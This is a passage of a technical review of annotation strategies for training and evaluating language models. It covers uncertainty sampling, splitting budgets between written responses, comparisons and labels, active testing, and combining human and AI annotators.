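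Prompt wording may affect borderline items most. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), changing the template changed which response a judge preferred most often in five of 20 cases. Verdicts became less consistent mainly on questions that were already close. The test covered only ten questions and two judges. But because uncertainty sampling looks for close cases, its first choices may be less stable than the rest of the pool.

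### What uncertainty scores predict

Cox and colleagues' AUROC results show that uncertainty can predict a model's errors fairly well on some question-answering tasks. Uncertainty is a much weaker guide to whether an answer will change when the prompt is reworded. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) asked a four-billion-parameter medical model whether patients' charts supported various instructions, using a base prompt and three rewordings. The rank correlation between the model's margin and the stability of its answers was only 0.204, with a p-value of 0.056. A developer who checks only low-margin answers could therefore miss many that depend on the wording.

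Poor uncertainty scores can make active selection worse than random selection. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) studied how to use human labels to correct a model's estimate of a quantity, such as the share of news headlines that contain misinformation. When they sampled people for a political survey by the uncertainty of a model trained on little data, the estimate was less precise than with random sampling. Sampling by GPT-4o's stated confidence also often led to imprecise estimates on text-labeling tasks, because the model reported high confidence in some wrong labels.

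Predicting errors is also different from predicting how much a label will improve training. *PromptAL* (2025) warns that during a cold start, the most uncertain items may not help the model learn much. The activation-based scores that Osman and colleagues tested did not reliably pick out useful in-context examples either, and the consistency score from Yi and colleagues needs the answers in advance. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Kolbeinsson and colleagues trained a model on the items their scores would select, so better error prediction has not yet been shown to lead to better training labels.

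### Remedies and their costs

Looking for one reliable wording is unlikely to work. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judge prompts on six features, including length, syntax and the role assigned to the model, and found that none consistently raised agreement between models. Kolbeinsson and colleagues instead searched for prompts that scored well on both accuracy and stability. In eight of nine model-task combinations, this produced more stable answers than searching for accuracy alone.

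Making answers more stable sometimes made them much less accurate. On the chart task, the share of Llama 4 Maverick's answers that changed with the wording fell from 31% to 4%, but accuracy fell from 63% to 53%. A prompt that made the model answer "yes" to everything would be perfectly stable, so the search also needs labeled examples to measure accuracy. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used 50, which would come out of the annotation budget.

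Averaging over paraphrases avoids picking one wording, but the work involved depends on what the developer rewords. Writing six versions of an instruction takes almost no effort because every item can use the same six, though a pool of 10,000 items then needs 60,000 predictions instead of 10,000. Rewording each item five times requires another 50,000 paraphrases, but it can also reveal sensitivity to the item's wording.

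The method in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases each question and returns a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A small network converts the language model's internal states into probabilities, which the method averages over the paraphrases. The sets were up to two to four times smaller than those based on raw probabilities, but most of the reduction came from the network, which needs labeled training data. Paraphrasing mainly made the sets more stable.

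The extra stability takes more computation, because one model has to write the paraphrases and the language model has to process each one. This may be acceptable when each label takes an expert half an hour, but not when it takes an annotator a few seconds.

Some items are also hard to paraphrase. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) excluded bare mathematical expressions and questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?" from its tests. A faulty paraphrase can create the disagreement it is supposed to measure. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which its creators later withdrew, one template accidentally reversed the meaning of the answers and made every judge look less stable.

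Ensembles can reveal disagreement between models, but several models can agree under one wording and all change their answers under another. A developer who wants to detect disagreement both between models and between wordings therefore has to test every model with every wording. Five models and six wordings would require 30 predictions per item. An ensemble of reward models that share one large network needs much less computation, but its members may share a sensitivity to wording. Even separate models can make similar mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine frontier judges from seven model families provided only about two judges' worth of independent information.

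A developer can first check whether rewording changes the ranking at all, which takes less work. Hua and colleagues tested whether models kept their order by averaging the rank correlation over every pair of templates, and a developer can do the same with queries. For the three questions in the example, the correlations are −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which average −0.33. When the ranking is this unstable, the developer has no reason to trust the choice from any one wording.

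The developer should also compare the items that would go to annotators, since a high correlation over the whole pool can hide changes among the top-ranked items. If two wordings each select 100 items from a pool of 10,000, chance would give an overlap of about one. An overlap of 90 would make averaging across wordings hardly worth the extra predictions, while an overlap of 20 would mean that most of the items selected depend on the wording. Testing three wordings on a random sample of 500 items takes only 1,000 more predictions than testing one.

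Random selection can limit the damage if the scores remain unreliable. Li and colleagues mix an active sampling rule with uniform sampling. In the simplest version, the probability of labeling item x is

(1 − ρ) × active probability of x + ρ × uniform probability,

where ρ runs from 0 for fully active sampling to 1 for fully random sampling. The method estimates the model's errors from an initial set of labels and moves ρ toward 1 when those estimates are poor.

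In this setting, each sampled label is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the active rule gives an item a 1% chance, a mistake on that item counts 100 times and can distort the whole estimate. Mixing the active rule equally with a uniform rate of 10% raises the chance to 5.5% and lowers the weight to about 18. With enough data, the best mixture is at least as precise as either rule alone. This guarantee covers statistical estimates but not training, where labels usually have equal weight and the aim is a better model.

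Choosing a fixed share of the labels at random is simpler. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in automated text labeling, tested an active sampling method that reserves 10% for uniform sampling. If a selected label is worth two random ones, a 10% random share makes 1,000 labels worth 1,900 random ones instead of 2,000, a loss of 5%. If bad uncertainty scores make a selected label worth only half a random one, the same share makes the 1,000 labels worth 550 random ones instead of 500. Such a small share offers little protection, but the 100 random labels let the developer test whether the model makes more mistakes on items with high uncertainty scores. If it doesn't, the developer can choose the rest at random.

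## Dividing a budget among kinds of supervision

A selection rule helps a developer choose items once the developer knows what people will do with them. The developer also has to decide how much of the budget to spend on written responses, comparisons and true labels, and how many labels to keep for testing the finished model.

### Equal gains for equal money

Let S(n₁, n₂) be a model's performance after training on n₁ written responses and n₂ comparisons, which cost c₁ and c₂ each. If the last dollar spent on comparisons improved the model more than the last dollar spent on written responses, the developer should move money to comparisons. At the best split, the two gains are equal:

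(∂S/∂n₁)/c₁ = (∂S/∂n₂)/c₂.

The exception is a kind of supervision so poor or so expensive that even the first dollar spent on it is wasted.

Suppose 100 more written responses would cost $1,000 and add 2 points, while 100 more comparisons would cost $100 and add 0.5 points. Comparisons would then add 5 points per $1,000 at first, and written responses would add 2. The developer should keep buying comparisons until 100 more of them add only 0.2 points.

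The gain from each kind of supervision is hard to measure because it depends on what other kinds the developer has already collected. Suppose a model scores 20% before either kind of supervision, 25% after comparisons alone, 50% after written responses alone and 65% after both. Comparisons add 5 points without the written responses and 15 points with them. A developer who tested each kind separately would undervalue comparisons.

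The first examples can even make a model worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human comparisons of summaries, first fine-tuning it on the preferred summaries and then running DPO. Before this training, the model's win rate against reference summaries was 41%. It fell to 20% with 230 comparisons, recovered with about 6,000 and reached 52% with 10,000. A pilot with 230 comparisons would have made the data look harmful. The two other models tested could barely summarize before training, so they had little ability to lose.

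### Written responses and comparisons

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) measured how the best split between written responses and comparisons changes with the size of the budget. They did more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using 100 to 20,000 examples for each of four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. Written responses made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples. Each model trained on the written responses first and then on the comparisons, usually with DPO.

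For budgets below about 1,000 examples, spending everything on written responses worked best. For larger budgets, mixtures of written responses and comparisons worked best, often with about three comparisons for every written response. In mathematics, however, even the best mixture did only modestly better than written responses alone.

On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples did about as well when 25% were written responses as 20,000 did when 75% were. The smaller set has 1,250 written responses and 3,750 comparisons, while the larger has 15,000 and 5,000. The larger set has more of both, but its 13,750 additional written responses brought almost no benefit. This is strong evidence that written responses stop helping beyond some number, but it doesn't show that comparisons keep helping indefinitely.

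### Why comparisons need a few written responses first

Training on comparisons alone worked badly, especially in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this a cold-start problem, which differs from the cold start in active learning. Here the untrained model often answers with a single word or phrase, while the training data contain step-by-step solutions in a fixed format.

One test question is to find the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the right answer is $104.

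| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Response |
|---|---|
| None | Says the boots cost $200, with no reasoning |
| 10,000 comparisons | Starts to reason, then repeats the same line without reaching an answer |
| 1,000 written solutions | Uses the right format but subtracts the $5 and answers $94 |
| 1,000 written solutions, then 9,000 comparisons | Adds the $5 and answers $104 |

The written solutions taught the model the format, and in this case the comparisons corrected the reasoning. Using written solutions for less than 10% of the examples removed most of the problem and improved results on analytical tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%. The benefit was more gradual for instruction following, where the untrained model's style was already closer to the goal.

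DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model probably explains part of the cold start, since weakening that penalty improved the mathematics results slightly. Training can also widen the gap in probability between two step-by-step solutions without making either one likely.

How the researchers made the mathematics data may exaggerate the effect. GPT-4o wrote the solutions and scored the responses for the comparisons. Those responses came from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 written solutions, so even the comparisons-only runs depended on written solutions, and their pairs looked quite unlike the untrained model's answers. Comparisons between the untrained model's own answers might have produced a different result.

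### How precise the split needs to be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for the range of budget splits that work nearly as well as the best one. They used similar tasks and the same five shares for written examples, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, splits that kept at least 90% of the best performance covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. They found similar patterns with GRPO, which uses a reward instead of comparisons.

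A 10% tolerance is generous. If the best split scores 80%, any split scoring at least 72% counts as near-optimal, and many developers would pay to avoid an eight-point loss. The range of near-optimal splits tended to widen as models grew, but Wang and colleagues caution that this may partly follow from the definition, since a higher best score allows a larger absolute loss.

They recommend finding the range of near-optimal splits with a small model and using it for a larger one, because these ranges carried over between model sizes more reliably than the single best split. This saves computation but not annotation. Testing every split of a 10,000-example budget requires 10,000 written responses and 10,000 comparisons, twice what the developer planned to buy. The method is therefore most useful when a similar task already has plenty of data.

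A smaller pilot would need fewer examples, but Wang and colleagues excluded budgets below 5,000 from their analysis of model size because the results were noisy. The advantage of written responses below 1,000 examples falls within this noisy range. That advantage is plausible given the cold start, but the 1,000-example threshold is only approximate.

### What human answers cost

Both studies first counted examples as if a written response and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues then cited prices for human annotation of $0.50 to $1.00 per written response and $0.67 per comparison, and described the ratio as between 2:1 and 1:1. But those prices give a ratio between about 0.75:1 and 1.5:1, so a written response could be cheaper than a comparison.

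Neither price is a good guide to the cost of supervising a chatbot. The $0.50 to $1.00 range in *Dynabench* (2021) is the cost of creating and checking short examples that test whether one sentence follows from another. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calculated the $0.67 by multiplying a list price of $0.11 per 50 words by the 304 words in an average summary comparison. That figure leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts.

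Banerjee and colleagues instead calculated a cost per sample by dividing the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Lambert gives a broader estimate for 2026.

| Item | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| Short written example, including checking | $0.50–$1.00 |
| Human comparison of two summaries, from a list price | $0.67 |
| Human comparison, from a crowdworker bill | $1.30–$1.55 |
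| Human comparison in 2026, according to Lambert | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt |
| Lawyer's judgment in *JudgmentBench* | About $16 |
| Mathematics solution written by GPT-4o | $0.0023 |
| Mathematics preference judgment by GPT-4o | $0.0011 |

None of the human prices covers a long written response. If an expert needs half an hour to write one, it could easily cost many times as much as a comparison.

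The cost of a mixture depends on the relative prices of its parts. For example, a mixture might have 1,000 written responses and 9,000 comparisons at $0.67 each, the proportions that removed the cold start in mathematics.

| Price of a written response | Total cost | Share of the money spent on written responses |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $6,530 | 8% |
| $1.00 | $7,030 | 14% |
| $10.00 | $16,030 | 62% |

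A tenth of the examples can therefore account for most of the cost. Because each written response costs $10, the developer should test whether 300 or 500 would be enough to teach the format.

Raghavendra and colleagues also recalculated their results with written responses priced from one-fifth to ten times as much as a comparison. At most of these prices, the best strategy was to buy some written responses and then spend mainly on comparisons. Spending mostly on written responses made sense only when the budget was small or the responses were much cheaper than comparisons. The researchers did this calculation for mathematics and instruction following on one model, and assumed that an example's quality doesn't change with its price.

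Both studies treated prompts as free and ignored computing costs. Ignoring computing costs is reasonable for human data, since Wang and colleagues put the cost of training at no more than $0.0003 per example. But prompts can be expensive if experts have to write them.

### True labels or comparisons

One can calculate the best split when the goal is to estimate a quantity rather than train a model. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL) for this. Its main example estimates how hedging phrases such as "I think" relate to the politeness of online requests.

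Two AI models first predict the politeness score of every request. A person can then say which prediction is closer to the truth, for a price of 1, or supply the true score, for a higher price ρ. The true score also shows which prediction is closer. Some requests therefore have the two predictions, a comparison and a true score, some have the predictions and a comparison, and the rest have only the predictions. Statisticians call this a monotone missing-data problem because each group has every kind of data that the next group has, plus one more.

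Let α₁ be the share of items with a true label and α₂ the share with only a comparison. In the simplest version, every item has the same chance of receiving each treatment, and the variance of the best estimate is proportional to

(e₁ − e₂)/α₁ + (e₂ − e₃)/(α₁ + α₂) + e₃.

Here e₁ is the total variation in what the items contribute to the estimate. The comparison, the two guesses and the item's features together predict e₂ of that variation, and the guesses and features alone predict e₃. The first term is therefore the information that only true labels provide, and the second is the information that comparisons add. The method chooses the shares that minimize the variance within the budget.

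The formula shows why comparisons can't replace true labels completely. As α₁ approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, unless a comparison already reveals everything a true label would. Comparisons are worth buying when

ρ > (e₁ − e₃)/(e₂ − e₃).

If a true label costs 1.5 times as much as a comparison, the comparison must provide more than two-thirds as much information as the label to be the better buy. If the label costs ten times as much, the comparison only has to provide more than a tenth as much.

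Suppose e₁ is 10, e₂ is 6 and e₃ is 2, so a comparison provides half the information in a true label. There are 1,000 items, a true label costs 5 and the budget is 300. Spending the whole budget on true labels buys 60 of them and gives a variance of about 135. The best split spends five-sixths of the budget on 50 true labels and the rest on 50 comparisons, which lowers the variance to 122, about 10% less.

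The equal-gain rule applies again, so at the best split, spending one more unit on comparisons reduces the variance by as much as spending it on true labels. The estimator combines all the answers at the end, so their order doesn't matter, unlike in language-model training, where written responses change how the model learns from later comparisons.

The full method also varies the shares by item, so that true labels go where they are likely to reduce the variance most. It weights each true label by the inverse of its chance of selection. Dong and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method does at least as well as spending the whole budget on randomly chosen true labels, even if some of its predictions are poor.

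These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- A comparison contains no mistakes and follows exactly from the true label and the two guesses.
- The AI guesses are free.
- The developer already has a first batch of items with true labels, which the method uses to plan the split.
- Every true label has the same price, and so does every comparison.

The first assumption is the least realistic, because people make mistakes, especially when two guesses are almost equally good. The experiment on 5,512 requests avoided such mistakes by calculating the comparisons from stored human scores. PCAL gave shorter confidence intervals than buying only true labels, and its intervals still contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended.

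In that experiment, true scores cost 20 to 200 times as much as comparisons, which strongly favors buying comparisons. An annotator has to read the request either way, so the real difference in cost may be much smaller. The final estimate also excluded the planning batch of 1,000 labeled requests, a loss that Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

PCAL does not train a language model. Its comparisons are judgments of which guess is closer to a known kind of truth, but essays in a preference comparison may have no true scores. Developers therefore can't use the formula to divide a training budget between written responses and preference comparisons.

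### Labels held back for testing

Test labels don't improve a model directly, so a rule based only on training gains would allocate nothing to them. But without them, the developer can't measure those gains or notice that a new batch of data has made the model worse.

Testing the model on labels that active learning has already collected saves money but can misstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a pool has 900 easy items, on which the model is right 95% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it is right 45% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 90%. If active learning selects 50 items of each kind, the model's average accuracy on those items is only 70%.

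Weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection can correct this bias. Each selected easy item then counts for 18 items in the pool and each hard one for 2, which brings the estimate back to 90%. But the correction works only if every item could have been selected. A rule that always takes the most uncertain items gives the others no chance, so no weights can make the sample represent them. Training on the selected labels creates a second bias in the opposite direction, because the model may have memorized the answers.

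The developer therefore needs separate test labels. Choosing them at random is the simplest method, but active testing can give a more accurate estimate from the same number of labels. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to predict where the tested model was likely to be wrong. They labeled more of those items, then weighted the results to remove the bias this introduced. On text classification, this lowered the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, and a model with seven billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion.

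Weighting works less well when models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the earlier method to such tasks and found it did no better than random sampling. The problem is caused by items on which the guiding model is confident but the tested model is wrong, because these items are unlikely to be selected and so carry a very large weight.

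Their own method avoids large individual weights by sampling from groups:

1. A smaller model answers every test item ten times.
2. The method puts items with no disagreement among the answers in one group and divides the rest into four groups by how much the answers differ in meaning.
3. It gives each group a number of labels proportional to N(√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where N is the size of the group and p is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one.
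4. It picks items at random within each group, then averages the results according to group size.

If two groups have 500 items each, with p equal to 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, a budget of 80 labels gives 30 to the first and 50 to the second. The constant 0.75 keeps the split from becoming extreme, which matters because the smaller model can be consistent but wrong. Random selection within each group keeps the estimate unbiased even when the smaller model is unreliable.

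On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, 144 labels chosen this way gave the same expected error as 200 random ones. On four benchmarks, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15.0% to 28.0%, with an average of 22.9%. Each figure comes from one pair of models at one budget. The method needs answers that a program can compare with a key, so Liu and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work.

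For a model that is right 80% of the time, 400 random test labels give a 95% margin of error of about four points either way. With the average saving, about 308 labels would give the same margin. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels, and a one-point difference between two models is only four answers out of 400. Many splits between written responses and comparisons perform similarly, so the test labels needed to find the best one could easily cost more than the improvement is worth.

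## Dividing the work between people and AI annotators

AI labels cost so little that a developer can have a model label everything and pay people to check only some of the results. But an AI annotator's mistakes are often systematic. If it mislabels one sarcastic comment, it will probably mislabel similar ones in the same way, and a model trained on those labels learns to make the same mistake.

Suppose the AI label for an item has a probability a of being right, and a person's label has a probability h. If a mistake on that item costs w, replacing the AI label with the person's is worth, on average,

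w(h − a).

Asking a person to annotate an item is most valuable when the AI is probably wrong, the error matters, and people do better than the AI on that item.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured the difference using crowd workers, who judged whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater with a search engine checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict.

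| Sentences | AI rater | People, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |

Using the people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. At the study's average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings per hour, the 280 sentences took about 60 hours to rate, or about two hours for each additional correct verdict. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

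### Finding likely mistakes with a reward model

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for mistakes in AI preference labels without using the AI's confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. For each pair, the system takes the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o chose and subtracts its score for the other one. It ranks the pairs by this gap.
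4. It reverses the labels with strongly negative gaps without asking anyone.
5. People label a batch of pairs from the low end of the remaining ranking.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with larger gaps. The process then returns to step 3.

After the last round, the reward model labels the whole dataset, which the developer can use for DPO.

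The gaps between the reward model's scores for the two responses help identify wrong labels because the model learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If GPT-4o labels most easy pairs correctly, those pairs dominate the training, and a wrong label tends to conflict with what the reward model has learned. For example, if GPT-4o's chosen response leads by 3 points, the system keeps the label. If it leads by only 0.2, the system sends the pair to a person, and if it trails by 3, the system reverses the label.

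This method can miss the most systematic mistakes. If GPT-4o always prefers answers with needless warnings, the reward model will learn that preference too, and the mislabeled pairs will have large gaps. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people about a few pairs with large gaps, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, so it is more likely to reveal a broad misunderstanding of the task than a mistake confined to one topic.

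The experiments used HH-RLHF, with 161,000 comparisons of assistant responses, and TL;DR, with 93,000 comparisons of summaries. Targeted labels covered 6% of HH-RLHF (roughly 9,700 pairs) and 7% of TL;DR (roughly 6,500 pairs). The table shows how often a model trained on each set of labels beat its starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
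| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% or 7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6% or 7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Cleaned human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels for every pair | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF matched full annotation, or did slightly better, with a small fraction of the labels. But the answers to its queries came from the datasets rather than from people working during the experiments, and Xu and colleagues had already changed many of those answers. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

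The cleaning probably removed many real mistakes, since the cleaned labels gave better results. It also made the test easier for RLTHF, because the simulated annotator's answers now followed patterns that one reward model had already learned and another could recover from fewer examples. The cleaning may also have reversed choices that people made for good but unusual reasons. The experiments show that 6% or 7% of the labels are enough to recover a cleaned dataset, which is easier than learning from the original human choices.

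The comparison with random labels also doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing which examples people label. Xu and colleagues report that each targeted label improved reward-model accuracy 15.9 times as much as a random one on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, but the random-label version kept all of GPT-4o's other labels, including the wrong ones. In a separate HH-RLHF test starting from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of RLTHF raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the method neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI labels, the same amount of targeted labeling reached only 75.8%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how the method uses the labels, as it did for CARE in mathematics.

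### Mistakes that more AI labels don't fix

An AI annotator's mistakes can depend heavily on the question. The first version of *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, an April 2026 study of hate speech on TikTok, reported that classifiers trained on 25,974 GPT-5.2 labels costing $43 had a similar F1 to those trained on 3,800 human labels costing $316. But the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels marked too many comments as hostile to immigrants, especially in discussions where hostility was hard to tell from criticism of policy.

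In the revised version, GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the human annotators: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. It labeled 21.8% of the pool hostile this way, compared with 30.2% when a single question covered both points. These labels cost $28 and outperformed the human ones on three of the four encoders. Filtering the pool cost another $6.

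The better prompt also removed most of the bias with GPT-5.2. Classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged an average of 2.13 comments as hostile for every hostile comment they missed. The average was 2.15 for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels from the two-question prompt, compared with 2.79 to 3.72 for those trained on its labels from the single-question prompt. It was 3.23 with Qwen3.5's labels, which also came from the two-question prompt.

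Other mistakes remained on comments about border control, where GPT-5.2 found hostility 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 55 points more often. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* suggests that words about borders often appear in negative comments, whatever the writer's view of immigrants. The topic was too small to affect the overall scores, but these mistakes would matter a great deal to a developer moderating a debate about borders. A modest set of human labels on that topic would reveal the mistakes, which another 10,000 GPT-5.2 labels would repeat.

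A second AI annotator might not reveal the first one's errors. In *Next Generation Active Learning*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace human annotators with several small language models and treat disagreement between their labels as a sign of error. They report performance comparable to human annotation. But in the TikTok study, both language models erred in the same direction on border control with every prompt and setting, so comparing their labels would have missed many of the mistakes.

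Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of a classifier's errors were made with confidence above 90%. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to people would therefore miss more errors if its classifier was trained on AI labels. Checking a small random sample of the confident cases would at least show how common such errors are.

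Active learning did not make human labels competitive on price. The 530 selected human labels would cost $44, more than labeling the whole pool with GPT-5.2, and on three of the four encoders they produced classifiers that scored 4.8 to 6.8 points lower than those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. The comparison put the human labels at some disadvantage, because each one used for training was a single person's opinion, while the test used the majority vote of three to six people, which a consistent AI annotator can match better than an individual does.

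### Whether active learning is obsolete

Selecting items carefully may still be worthwhile even if a language model can label a whole pool for $28. Most researchers thought so in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, a survey of 144 people who work on language processing (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025). Of the 138 who had run short of labeled data, 94% said that a lack of annotation still limited supervised learning, and only 30% considered AI-generated training data a viable solution for their own tasks.

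Sixty-three respondents had used active learning, and 33 described recent projects with human annotators. They considered 91% of these projects successful but found active learning effective in only 67%. Uncertainty sampling was still the most common selection rule. Only two projects used models with a billion parameters or more, so the answers mostly concern small classifiers and provide little evidence about training a chatbot.

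The survey probably overstates enthusiasm for active learning, because Romberg and colleagues personally invited 601 researchers who had published on it. The survey ran in December 2024 and January 2025, before GPT-5.2 existed. When asked about future trends, respondents most often predicted that language models would take over at least part of the annotation. Many of the obstacles they reported were practical, such as unsuitable tools, the effort of setting up a system and uncertainty about how much it would save.

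Waiting for a model to retrain between rounds of annotation turned out to be a smaller problem than expected. More than half of the respondents with experience of active learning would accept a wait of a day, which is long enough to retrain a reward model. Methods such as RLTHF could therefore work with real annotators if the batches were large.

### Items that take longer to label

A selection rule can account for the extra time it takes to read long reviews by dividing each item's score by its reading time. But if the rule treats reading time as proportional to length, it can select mostly short texts for labeling.

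Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya (2026), in *CAL-Log*, argue that people skim long texts, so the cost should rise more slowly. Their selection score is

H(x) / (α + β log(1 + L(x))),

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction and L is the length of the text. The constant α covers the time needed to switch to a new item, and β reflects how much longer the annotator takes over longer texts. The system updates both from the annotator's recent times.

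Suppose a system scores texts by dividing their entropy by their annotation time. A 50-word text has an entropy of 0.3 and a 500-word text has an entropy of 0.6. If time is assumed to be proportional to length, the long text takes ten times as long, so the short one scores five times higher. Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya estimate that the long text takes only about 1.6 times as long. Its score is then 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, compared with 0.3 for the short text, so the system selects the long one.

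The method was tested on ten text classification datasets with simulated annotation times. On the six where models reached an F1 of 0.80, reaching that score took an average of 148.5 minutes with uncertainty sampling, 93.7 with random selection, 38.3 with the logarithmic rule and 32.3 with the proportional rule. Uncertainty sampling was slower than random selection, probably because it chose too many long texts.

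The experiment cannot show that the logarithmic rule describes real people. The simulated annotator needed three seconds per item plus 0.24 seconds per word, before allowances for fatigue and random variation. A 500-word text therefore took about eight times as long as a 50-word one, which is much closer to the tenfold difference under the proportional rule than to the 1.6-fold difference under the logarithmic rule. Even so, the logarithmic rule had a slightly better average over the whole run. In a separate trial, 42 people used a live version, and 71% said its description of their reading style was at least partly right. The trial did not measure whether the rule saved them time.

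### Choosing whom to ask

Annotators, like items, differ from one another. In the TikTok study, pairs of annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on clear topics but only 56% to 69% on contested ones. They agreed more often about whether a comment mentioned immigrants than about whether it was hostile.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that choose the annotator and the comparison together. They add a reliability β to the Bradley-Terry model:

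P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B)]).

An annotator with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the response with the higher score. If p is the probability of picking the higher-scoring response, one answer provides β²p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the difference in scores.

| True difference in scores | Annotator with β = 2 | Annotator with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
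| 1 | 0.42 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.026 |

When the difference is 1, an answer from the reliable annotator provides about as much information as seven from the less reliable one, so it would be the better purchase even at five times the price. When the difference is 4, the reliable annotator is almost certain to pick the better response, so its answer provides very little information about how large the difference is, and the less reliable annotator's answer provides more. A developer would get more from the same budget by giving difficult comparisons to reliable annotators and skipping the obvious ones.

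Giving a person a single β treats them as equally reliable on every subject, but a nurse may judge medical answers well and programming answers badly. Some methods that Liu, Shi and Sun cover let reliability vary with the type of prompt. The reliability estimates can still be wrong when people have different values. An annotator who consistently prefers cautious answers may look unreliable in a group that prefers direct ones, and sending that person fewer queries would leave less of the minority view in the data. The developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow before deciding whose answers are reliable.

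### When people copy the AI

An AI label can influence the person who checks it, even if checking looks easier than making a new label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested for this influence in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, such as ones about vaccines in New York. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, while others worked without help.

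On the vaccine discussions, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and the majority vote of five workers was 40% when the workers had no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's labels. Workers also took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per item compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the extra time may have gone to an additional question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

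The copied labels made GPT-4 look much better than it was. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The conclusions about the community also changed, as the number of quotations in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data rose from 4 to 19. The themes were subjective, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements, but a developer who tested GPT-4 against the reviewed labels could not tell whether they were.

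Annotators' accuracy depends on which parts of an AI rater's output they see. Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers different parts of this output for the sentences on which the AI was least confident. When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. Showing search results and quoted evidence without a verdict raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong.

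Having people rate the low-confidence sentences with this evidence raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the same pool of workers had given the unassisted ratings earlier. In an even later round, people working without help had improved enough to bring the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the full output with the AI's confidence lowered their accuracy. A developer who sends likely AI mistakes to people should therefore hide the AI's label, at least until those people have given their own.

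### Paying people to find rare mistakes

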